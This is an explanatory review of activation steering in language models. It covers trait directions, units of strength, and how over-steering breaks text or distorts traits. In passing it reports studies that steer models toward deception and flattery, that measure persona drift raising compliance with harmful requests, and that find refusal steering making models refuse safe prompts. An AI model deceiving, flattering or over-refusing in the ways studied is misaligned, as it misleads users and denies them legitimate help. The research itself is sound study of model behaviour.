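# When Steering a Language Model Too Far Toward a Good Trait Does Harm

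## How steering works and what counts as too far

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with a trait, such as honesty, compassion or caution, and adds a multiple of it to those numbers while the model writes its answer. Because the model's weights don't change, the researcher can strengthen the trait in one answer without affecting the next. Researchers have used the method to change how often models refuse requests, to reduce flattery and invented facts, and to get honest answers from a model instructed to deceive.

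Researchers choose how strongly to steer, and there is no settled method for choosing. Weak steering may have no effect, while strong steering can turn the text into gibberish, make a cautious model refuse ordinary questions, or improve the trait while something else gets worse. This can happen with good traits too, because the arithmetic is the same whichever trait the direction represents.

### From text to a trait direction

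A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token and repeats the process. The values in the list at one layer for one token are called an activation. An activation has thousands of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning.

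Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 26 reaches every later layer. At layer 80, the sum still includes that vector, along with whatever the layers in between computed from it. Steering also relies on the hypothesis that models encode many high-level traits along straight lines in this space, so that moving an activation along a line gives more or less of the trait.

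To find the line, researchers collect responses with and without the trait, average the activations of each group, and subtract. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used 50 scenarios for honesty. In each, the model plays an agent that made a specific mistake in an earlier session, for example missing a security hole in a code review, and the user who suffered from it now asks what happened. The model answered every question twice. Its two sets of instructions differed only in the closing line, which told it either to report truthfully or to deflect. Averaging over the tokens of each response gave 50 honest points and 50 dishonest points at every layer. The trait direction is the arrow from the dishonest mean to the honest one:

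v = μ₊ − μ₋

Herbster and colleagues took their direction from a logistic regression, a classifier that looks for the best flat boundary between two groups, and compared it with the direction from plain subtraction. On Llama, the two versions of the honesty direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For compassion, the similarity was 0.98 or higher on both models they tested. It fell to 0.80 for honesty on Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, where honest and dishonest activations overlap more. The choice of method therefore makes little difference unless the groups separate poorly.

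Researchers also choose what to subtract. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, distinguish a contrastive version, where the second group shows the opposite of the trait, from a random version, where the second group is whatever the model writes from an empty prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took a model's average activations while it behaved as its usual helpful self and subtracted its average activations while it played hundreds of characters. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about 171 emotions. Their direction for "calm" is the average activation over the calm stories minus the average over all the emotions. Each subtraction removes what the two sides share and keeps every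 difference between them, including unintended ones.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need pairs of responses. This is a second network that learns to split activations into many parts, called features. Each feature is rarely active and has its own direction. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

### The push

Additive steering then changes each activation h at the chosen layer to

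h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. To see what this does to the trait, it helps to reduce each activation to one number. The projection of h is how far h lies along the trait direction: p = h · v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Putting the two together gives

p′ = p + α‖v‖

with ‖v‖ for the length of v. The present value of p has no influence on the size of the push. A token that already lies deep in honest territory gets exactly as much added as one that lies deep in dishonest territory.

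Suppose, using invented numbers, that responses with the desired trait have a mean projection of 6 and responses with the opposite trait have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Three tokens have projections of 1, 5 and 7. The researcher adds 4 to each projection, which is the gap between the two means. This seems moderate, because it is just enough to move an average response with the opposite trait to the average for the desired trait. The tokens' projections become 5, 9 and 11.

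The first token, the one that needed help, ends up within one standard deviation of the desired mean. The token that started at 7 was fine already and now sits five standard deviations above the desired mean. If projections followed a bell curve, an ordinary desired response would land that high about once in 3.5 million times. Halving the push does not solve the problem. The tokens then go to 3, 7 and 9, so the bad one is still closer to the opposite group than to the desired one while the good one is three standard deviations too high. The three tokens started 6 units apart and stay 6 units apart at any strength, and no value of α suits them all. (A floor, which lifts only the tokens below a set projection, would leave the good ones where they are.)

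### Why a "5" is not a "5"

The push of 4 could appear in a paper under several different numbers, because researchers measure α in different units.

One common unit of steering strength is the length, or norm, of the model's activations. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use it in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* because norms vary widely with depth and between model families, so one fixed number would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. They scale each steering vector to the norm of the activation at the token where they add it, and try strengths from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues instead scale to the average norm over a large set of text. Sofroniew and colleagues tested how emotions shift a model's preferences at a strength of 0.5, meaning the vector was half as long as a typical activation.

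Herbster and colleagues use two units of steering strength in one paper. For additive steering, α = 1 is the gap between the honest and dishonest means, and they try values from 1 to 5. Another of their methods moves tokens with low projections up to a target projection. There, α is the number of standard deviations between the desired mean and the higher target, and it ranges from 0 to 36. For sparse autoencoder features, researchers often measure strength in multiples of the feature's largest value on some reference text.

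The table converts the invented example into each of these units. It uses two more invented numbers, an average activation norm of 40 and a largest feature value of 8.

| Unit of strength | Size of one unit | A push of 4 appears as | A "5" would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the desired group | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average activation norm | 40 | 0.1 | 200 |
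| Largest value of the feature | 8 | 0.5 | 40 |

Some methods rotate an activation toward the trait direction instead of adding to it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares rotations of up to 180 degrees with additive steering at coefficients from −10 to 10. There is no fixed conversion between coefficients and angles, because the angle depends on the activation's original length. In the invented example, a push of 4 turns a token at projection 5 by about 6 degrees if its activation has length 40, and by about 16 degrees if it has length 10.

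The same α can mean different things in two papers even when they use the same unit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also multiply a difference of means, but they raise α as high as 200 because they want to know what happens in the limit. The size of the gap between the means depends on which two groups are compared, and milder negative examples would make it smaller. The effect of steering depends on which tokens are steered, too. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward honesty at layer 26 with α = 4, under instructions to deceive. When they steered every token, including the prompt, the honesty score rose from 24 to 75 out of 100. When they steered only the response tokens, with the same direction, layer and α, it reached 38. A strength reported without its unit, layer and token positions is close to meaningless, and comparing such numbers across papers is worse than making no comparison.

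### What goes wrong

People say that steering "degrades the model" and mean at least three different things by it.

Steering too strongly can make the text repetitive, ungrammatical or unrelated to the question. For some traits and layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found ranges of steering strength where the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the output degenerated. Researchers measure this failure most often, usually by asking another model to score coherence.

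A trait can become excessive while the text stays fluent. Over-refusal is the standard example, since a polite, well-written refusal of a harmless request would still score well on fluency. Steering too far can also change the nature of the trait. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from their usual assistant persona, the models at first became more willing to take on a role. Asked for its name while playing a software debugger, a Qwen model introduced itself as Alex Carter, an experienced developer. Under stronger steering, it became mystical rather than more committed to the role, calling itself C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code.

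Steering can also leave the trait roughly where the researcher wanted it but worsen something else. This side effect can occur without any loss of fluency or general ability. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20, and found that scores on a broad knowledge test held up fairly well between −5 and 5. Within that range, turning up a feature for an anti-abortion stance raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while turning up the feature for immigration itself raised it by 3.9 percent. The scores were noisy because they were based on ten samples per question, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise. A researcher who checked only the knowledge test would have missed this side effect.

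These failures can occur together and be hard to tell apart. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, toward refusal made it refuse more safe prompts and also lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a test question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The excess caution and the loss of ability were separate effects of the same steering, and fixing the first would not have fixed the second.

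Harm that looks like over-steering may instead occur because the direction doesn't carry the trait named in its label. For example, Anthropic had a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. The model may have brought up gender more often, and the test may have counted this as bias. Another possible explanation is that the label described the text on which the feature was active, not the effect of steering with it. A feature that is active on discussions of bias won't necessarily reduce bias when someone turns it up.

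Directions computed from averaged responses have the same weakness, because subtraction keeps every difference between the groups. To demonstrate this, Xenos and colleagues took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and skewed the example texts so that about 90 percent came from a single cluster of topics. The direction they got by subtracting means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic, so it captured mostly the topic and only partly the concept. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that ends at 2. Removing the topic component from the direction brought the score back to 0.583, which shows that the contamination caused the drop. This skew was deliberate and severe, but contamination also happens unintentionally. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that factors unrelated to emotion could change their emotion projections. They reduced the problem by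 removing from each emotion direction the main ways in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, but they still expect some contamination to remain.

The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. If a good direction does harm at high strength, lowering α may help. If the direction mostly represents something other than the intended trait, lowering α only weakens the wrong effect, and the researcher needs new examples or a cleaner direction.

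### Out of range and harmful are different claims

Over-steering needs a definition of "over", and there are two candidates that are easy to run together.

The natural range of a trait is the spread of projections that occur when the unsteered model handles ordinary inputs. One can measure it without deciding what is good or bad, but the result depends on which inputs count as ordinary. Lu and colleagues measured theirs on 912,000 responses, in which the model sometimes acted as itself and sometimes played a character. A narrower sample can mislead. On Llama, Herbster and colleagues found that everyday instructions and exam questions have projections around or below the boundary between honest and dishonest answers, even though exam questions involve no lying. A range measured only on honest confessions would have excluded much of the model's routine work.

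The operating range is the set of strengths, or projections, at which the trait improves while named harms stay under stated limits. The range depends on a judgement about which harms to count and how much of each to allow, so it changes when that judgement does. Herbster and colleagues pick the setting with the highest trait score among those that keep at least 90 percent of the coherence of the unsteered model when it is given good instructions. In their tests on personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues require more than 85 percent on both fluency and sticking to the task. Both rules assess only text quality, so a setting can pass and still do other damage. On Llama, the additive settings that passed the 90 percent rule lowered scores on all three of the capability tests that Herbster and colleagues ran afterwards.

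The two ranges may not coincide, so trouble may not begin exactly where the natural range ends. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a formal version of the assumption that they do into its model of steering, using a factor that falls steadily as the push carries activations away from the region where they normally lie. This is a reasonable simplification, but the paper presents it as an assumption, so it is not evidence that distance causes harm.

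There are good reasons to doubt that activations outside a model's normal range are tightly linked to harm. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, checked several common ways of editing activations and found that all of them produced values the model does not produce by itself, often with the intended behaviour intact. Some such departures cannot change the result of the next step of the computation. If that step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the added vector u satisfies Wu = 0, then W(h + u) = Wh, however long u is. Grant and colleagues call departures of this type harmless, and call a departure pernicious when it activates pathways that are inactive in normal use.

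An edit's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it gets the right answer through a legitimate mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew exactly which edits got the right answer through a planted pathway. These pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts. They scored each distance measure by how often it placed a wrong-pathway edit further from natural activations than a legitimate one, with 0.5 being chance. Two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", which means the wrong-pathway edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the legitimate ones. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. In one version of the experiment, they spread the planted signal over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within the range that covers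 99.8 percent of its normal values, so that only the combination was unnatural. An activation can therefore be abnormal as a whole even when a single projection of it is within its natural range.

These pathways were artificial, and the harm was a wrong conclusion about how the model works, not a bad answer to a user. There is less evidence about bad answers, but it suggests the same thing. Lu and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its assistant persona and how often it then complied with harmful requests. The two were moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.52). But a model playing a demon complied more often than one playing an angel, even though both had moved about equally far.

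So distance carries some information about harm, but not enough to set a limit. The additive setting that worked best for honesty on Llama was a push of four gaps, where one gap is the distance between an average honest answer and an average dishonest one. On the invented scale, that push would move the token at 7 to 23. The judge still gave the text 89 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 without steering under honest instructions. No one could have predicted this from the geometry, and finding it out took a run at each strength, with separate scores for the trait, the text and the abilities that the push was supposed to leave alone.

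## What happens as the steering strength rises

Researchers test the effect of steering strength by fixing a direction, raising the strength in steps and scoring the output at each step. In nearly all of these sweeps, text quality falls once the steering is strong enough. The trait keeps rising in some studies, levels off in others, and rises and then falls in a comparison of 50 behaviours. Much of this difference comes from how researchers treat answers that no longer make sense.

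### Anthropic's sweep of Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic published millions of sparse autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers turned up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge. This was a good demonstration but didn't measure anything, so the company followed it that October with the 29-feature study. Most of its features were related to social bias or politics. The team tried each at nine strengths, called "steering factors", and admitted that the range of −20 to 20 was arbitrary.

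The broad knowledge test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. PubMedQA, an exam on medical research, gave about the same safe range of −5 to 5, and accuracy on both dropped sharply outside it. At the extremes, the model sometimes became unusable. To the team's surprise, all 29 features had roughly the same limits, although the list included refusal, Asian food and American history as well as racism and ageism. This suggests that where the exam scores collapsed depended more on the steering strength than on the feature's meaning. The limits are approximate, though, because the team tested only nine strengths.

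We have to read the model's answers to see what went wrong beyond a steering strength of 5, because exam scores don't show it. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes three answers to a prompt asking the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it gave one ending with "she", then explained that women have historically dominated nursing but that there are many male nurses too. At 12, it said hello and talked about getting more men into elementary teaching.

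The answer at strength 12 is readable English, but it is entirely about gender representation. It shows too much of the trait and no longer addresses the task. A model in this state would fail an anatomy exam for a different reason than a model producing incoherent text, but the accuracy curve would look the same.

Within the range where exam scores held steady, the effects on bias were mixed. The gender bias awareness feature raised the scores for gender and age bias, possibly because its label is misleading or the test is flawed. The team also suggested that some effects crossed from one topic to another because the model's concepts are correlated. They acknowledged a weakness in their method, which applied the steering to the user's question as well as the answer and so may have changed how the model read the question. All of these explanations could apply without excessive steering.

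Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", did reduce bias. Turning up either one tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories of the test, most of all for age, disability and physical appearance. Between factors 0 and 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age score by 17 percent and the disability score by 7 percent, though the overall score fell by only about 3 percent. Accuracy on the same test fell slightly with the neutrality feature and held steady with the multiple-perspectives feature.

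Even when the trait is neutrality, someone has to decide where the middle is. Turning up a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, which Anthropic read as a move to neutral ground. A model picking at random between two options would also score 50 percent, though the exam results make random picking unlikely at these strengths. The same feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 percent. On both topics it moved the model to the right, and whether that is balance or a political shift depends on where the model started.

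Prompts can overshoot too. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. When the prompt said the model generally opposed abortion, 83 percent of its answers were anti-abortion, but this fell to 68 percent when the prompt said it opposed abortion in all circumstances. So the trait rose and then fell as the prompts got stronger, even though no one altered the activations. The abortion prompts also affected answers about immigration. A moderately pro-choice prompt produced 16 percent anti-immigration answers, and a moderately anti-abortion prompt produced 51 percent. The comparison was small, and the appendix doesn't explain the drop from 83 to 68 percent, but damaged activations may not be the cause of every such curve.

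### Fifty behaviours and an inverted U

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) is the standard reference for a trait that rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, toward 50 behaviours: personas such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and flattery, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they used 200 examples to compute a difference in mean activations at layer 15, then added 1 to 20 times that vector. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question, with a separate call for each score.

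Trait scores rose with steering strength at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell as soon as the strength increased and approached zero at the top of the range. A few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, continued to benefit from stronger steering. Bas and Novak's January 2026 revision of the paper, *What Can We Actually Steer?*, reports the same findings in its abstract.

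Steering produced less relevant and less coherent text than simply telling a model how to behave. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for a prompted Llama model and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. Mean coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. The paper describes these as averages across all trials. If they include steering strengths of 15 or 20, which nobody would use in practice, they overstate how much steering at a sensible strength reduces relevance and coherence.

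The harm also varied with the kind of behaviour, but the paper gives two conflicting rankings and doesn't reconcile them. In the sweep, personality traits peak lower and fade earlier than personas do. In the comparison with prompting, steering scores 90.8 on personality traits and only 67.1 on personas, while prompting the same model scores 87.9 and 88.7. Steering does badly on public figures in both, and in the comparison it scores 51.4 against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the facts needed to play Marie Curie, which seems right at least for public figures.

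The size of the difference between examples with the trait and examples without it did not predict how well steering worked. Across the 50 behaviours, its correlation with the trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper describes this difference in one place as between activations and in another as between the examples' trait scores, so it's unclear which of these failed as a predictor. Either way, the result doesn't support picking a steering strength from a statistic of the examples alone.

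More examples did help for the vegan persona. Directions built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while directions built from many kept improving as the strength rose and broke down later. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the direction. They say about 10 examples are enough to find it, and 100 or more make it clean enough for a harder push. Part of the effect may come from how strength is measured. Strength multiplies the raw difference between the two groups, and that difference shrank as the number of examples grew, so a strength of 8 may be a smaller push with many examples than with few.

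### Whether the trait falls or only the text

Past the peak, coherence in this study was falling toward zero, so the judge may have had little left to score. The model could be writing fluent answers that show less of the trait or a distorted version of it, or it could be writing nonsense in which the judge finds no trait.

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an extreme case of nonsense output. At a coefficient of 2.5, in the least constrained version of the method, coherence fell by 90 points and the trait score by about 10. The sample output consists almost entirely of the words "just", "it", "right" and "all", in no order that forms a sentence. Anyone who plotted only the trait score would see a mild decline and might conclude that the model was just showing the trait slightly less.

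When researchers leave out broken text, the fall tends to disappear. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) tested three personality traits over a range of strengths and discarded every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50 percent. (Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and it is high for garbled text.) In the remaining settings, the trait rose steadily with positive strengths and fell steadily with negative ones. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward each of seven types of question. As the strength increased, the match with the target type improved, while the score for fluency and format declined. The plots connect the points only where that score is above 4.0. The best match was above 0.9 for four types, about 0.7 for two others and 0.6 for the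 last.

This is decent evidence that broken text accounts for much of the inverted U, but it can't account for all of it, because some fluent answers also go wrong. The answer about elementary teachers and the coder in Lu and colleagues' experiment who prayed to the god of the code both went past the point where the trait was useful, but neither was gibberish. Filtering for fluency also removes answers at the highest steering strengths, so the filtered curve doesn't show what the trait would have done at those strengths if the text had stayed fluent.

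*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at the same level of coherence, so a method can't look better merely because someone ran it at a gentler setting. For each method, it searches strengths between 0 and 10 by testing the midpoint and keeping the half that should contain the target coherence, repeating until the interval is narrower than 0.01. It then estimates the trait score at the target by interpolating between the nearest coherence levels above and below it. The search assumes that coherence only falls as strength rises, which fits most sweeps. Equally coherent answers can still differ in whether they address the question, so relevance needs its own score.

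Some damage can be measured without a judge. When Herbster and colleagues raised the strength of additive steering on Qwen3.6-27B, cross-entropy, which is high when a text is improbable, rose at the higher strengths, where their judge also reported a loss of coherence. The answers did not get longer, so endless repetition was probably not the main problem. Repetition did get much worse in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steered for lower toxicity, for fear and for sadness. In all three cases the effect grew with strength and then levelled off, while perplexity and repetition got sharply worse beyond the chosen setting. With a curve like this, the last increases in strength do a lot of damage and add almost nothing to the trait, even though the trait never falls.

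Which steering strength looks best also depends on what researchers measure. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and storm, as in Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamship in a typhoon. At each of 28 layers, it tested eight strengths, from 0.05 to 0.5 times the layer's average activation norm. Strong steering in the middle layers worked best according to a probe, a classifier for the trait, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged coherence, rated strongly steered text as worse. The paper kept only settings with an average coherence above 2.5, then chose eight that covered a range of intensities. Steering from calm to storm was also easier than steering from storm to calm.

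A single number for each trait can hide all of this. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classifies traits by how their scores change between no steering and a coefficient of 2.5, averaged over several layers. For some traits, the average score fell when the model was steered toward the trait. This might be a true reversal, or it might come from one or two layers where the text became incoherent and lowered the average, or from a trait so strong at the outset that it had little room to rise. Without coherence scores at each layer and strength, the average is consistent with all three explanations.

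### Lost abilities and unrelated outputs

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user never adjusts the steering strength. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that converts a request such as "be funny" into edits to sparse autoencoder features. They tested 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that were made to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

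| Model | Method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
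| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Results for individual requests varied widely around the averages. On the smaller model, steering toward concise or diplomatic answers left accuracy at 60.8 percent, while steering toward an educational style reduced it to 24.7 percent, about the same as guessing among four options. Steering toward humour lowered accuracy to 32.2 percent and coherence to 1.4 out of 5.

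In the humour study, steering raised behaviour scores for humorous, emotional and motivational answers from around 1 to between 4 and 5 in most cases, while the text became close to incoherent. So a judge doesn't reliably lower the trait score when an answer becomes incoherent, even though the string of "just" and "it" got a low score. The same problem could affect one of the more alarming findings of Bas and Novak, that steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points relative to prompting. A judge asked to look for hallucination could easily mistake a muddled answer that drifts off the question for a hallucinated one.

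Sprejer and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the steering mechanism, because prompting for the same behaviours did not lower accuracy. The prompting result is weaker evidence than it seems, because on the 70B model the prompts raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, and accuracy held partly because the behaviour barely changed. The runs that combined prompting with steering support the claim better. On the 8B model, using both methods produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone, and the model still answered more questions correctly. If the behaviour itself were the problem, accuracy should have dropped further.

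Some of the accuracy loss came from incoherent text. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and missing tags mostly occurred in incoherent responses. Among individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.30 on both models. The least coherent responses were right 30 to 35 percent of the time, and the most coherent were right 70 to 90 percent of the time. But a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation, so coherence is a poor substitute for checking the answers. The study used one default strength, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as steering gets stronger. A weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

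Aggregate scores can also hide side effects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed the stereotypes in pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text. In fine-tuned models, which include nearly all the models people talk to, it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs. An aggregate score can miss this difference because it changes in both cases. The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so steering along one of them also affects unrelated behaviours. If that's correct, weaker steering would reduce the effect on stereotypes as well as the side effects, without becoming more selective.

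### Where the break comes

Different models break at different steering strengths. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered several small models toward and away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Mistral 7B wrote usable text at every tested strength from −2.5 to 2.5. At −6, which steers away from sycophancy, it produced nothing usable in any of the five configurations. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed below the collapse threshold throughout the range.

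Steering within the limit didn't guarantee a benefit either. Llama 3.1 8B was least sycophantic at a strength of −1.5, but the difference from −2.5 and from no steering was within the margin of error. On this evidence, a mild push might not make Llama measurably less flattering, and copying a stronger setting to Mistral might produce no answers.

For some targets, there may be no usable strength. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make models of different sizes give a wrong answer about a bird, the caracara, by steering with pairs of examples about owls and hawks. The author plotted the share of answers containing "owl" alongside failures on five simple Python problems. The gap between the two curves is the range of strengths at which steering works without too much damage. Smaller models had such a range, but the larger ones did not, because they became incoherent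 before they gave the wrong answer.

Sprejer and colleagues found that their larger model held up better under steering, though its behaviour still changed. The two results are compatible if steering easily changes a large model's tone but not the facts it states. However, one bird and five coding problems are thin evidence for a general rule, and Auto Steer's default may simply have steered the 70B model less strongly.

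*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a model with 1.5 billion parameters to rely more on the text it was given, using coefficients from 10 to 40. It compared the side effects with those of a random direction of matched size, as a control for the damage a meaningless push would do. At a coefficient of 20, steering toward the text helped on 10.2 percent of inputs and hurt on none. MMLU accuracy went from 42.3 to 40.0 percent, but this change was within noise for 1,000 questions, and the random direction had a comparable effect. Recall without any supporting text stayed near its starting value of 31.6 percent up to a coefficient of 25, then fell to 29.8 percent at 30 and 28.2 percent at 40.

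The paper also reports KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their unsteered values. It was 0.019 at a coefficient of 10, 0.076 at 20 and 0.303 at 40. Each doubling of the coefficient roughly quadrupled the divergence, with no sudden jump in the range. Steering along the random direction gave 0.011, 0.041 and 0.181 at the same coefficients, more than half as much each time. Most sweeps leave out this comparison, and without it a researcher can't separate the harm caused by too much of a trait from the harm that any steering of that strength would cause.

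## Why a large push breaks the model or reverses the trait

Researchers have several explanations for why strong steering does damage. Some account for incoherent text, while others allow for the trait to reverse while the text stays readable. The simplest explanation involves only the model's last step, where it picks the next token.

### How one token takes over

Before picking a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and steering adds 0, α and 0.5α to them. The trait favours the second token most, and the third is loosely related to the trait.

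| α | Logits | First token | Favoured token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2, 11, 5 | below 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

At α = 1 the model still often picks other tokens, but at α = 10 it almost always picks the favoured one. Because steering adds the same push at every step, it favours the same token again at the next step. If the logits stayed the same, the model at α = 10 would have a 77 percent chance of writing that token 100 times in a row. At α = 1, it would write it even ten times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. This may explain why strongly steered text becomes repetitive.

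The third token's probability rises and then falls, although steering always raises its logit. It falls because the favoured token's logit rises twice as fast.

The example leaves out much of what a real model does. A real model computes new logits after each token, which can break a loop or reinforce it. Researchers also usually steer at a middle layer, and later layers transform the push, so its effect on the logits may not be proportional to α. Real models also rescale their activations, which changes what happens when α is very large.

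### How the push drowns out the prompt

Language models normalise their activations, rescaling them to a roughly fixed length before each layer's computation and again before the final logits. The longer the push added to an activation, the less the original activation contributes after rescaling.

A large enough push leaves the rest of the model with almost the same input whatever the user asked. If a push is added at right angles to an activation of length 40, and the sum is rescaled to length 40, the original part keeps 99.5 percent of its size after a push of 4, 71 percent after 40, 10 percent after 400, and 1 percent after 4,000. If two such activations, from different prompts, are also at right angles to each other, adding the same push of 40 to both narrows the angle between them from 90 degrees to 60. A push of 400 narrows it to 8 degrees, and a push of 4,000 to less than 1.

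Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this. The added vector stays in the residual stream until the last layer, while the contributions of the layers in between stay bounded because each layer reads a normalised input. As α grows, the logits therefore approach

LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation and W is the matrix that converts activations to logits. The prompt does not appear in this formula. Unlike in the three-token example, the logits stop growing, so the probabilities settle at fixed values and no single token has to reach 1. When the researchers set α to 200, the most likely next tokens for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For "lying" they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". These words are on topic, but a model that draws from the same list whatever the question is can't answer anything.

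The result describes a limit and doesn't give the strength at which problems start. The worked example is also simplified, because a real push is rarely at right angles to the activation and real normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.

The damage from a large push depends on the activation's length as well as its angle to the trait direction, so the prompt's shrinking share doesn't fully explain it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the two separately on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, rotating each activation to a chosen angle and then varying its length. Classifiers could recognise a concept about equally well with or without the activation's length, and did little better than chance with the length alone, so the angle carries the concept. But length affected text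 quality. At the strongest setting, a cosine of 0.7 with the trait direction, perplexity was always lowest when activations were 20 percent longer than the originals. Modest lengthening cut perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 and hardly changed the trait.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that keeping an activation's length fixed during steering leaves too little room for its other content. An activation that starts at right angles to the trait direction and is steered to a cosine of 0.7 keeps 71 percent of its other content at fixed length, and 86 percent if steering also lengthens it. But the next layer normalises its input, which should cancel the extra length. The extra length still has an effect later, because each later layer adds its output to a longer vector and so changes it proportionally less. Later layers may do some of the damage when they react to a steered activation, and a longer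 activation may be less affected by them.

### A theory of steering strength

The three-token example is a small case of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups, one for each concept. In their illustration, the groups are lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each prompt contains tokens from only one group, and a token is more likely after a prompt from its own group. They assume the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. Their simplified model has no normalisation and no layers after the steering.

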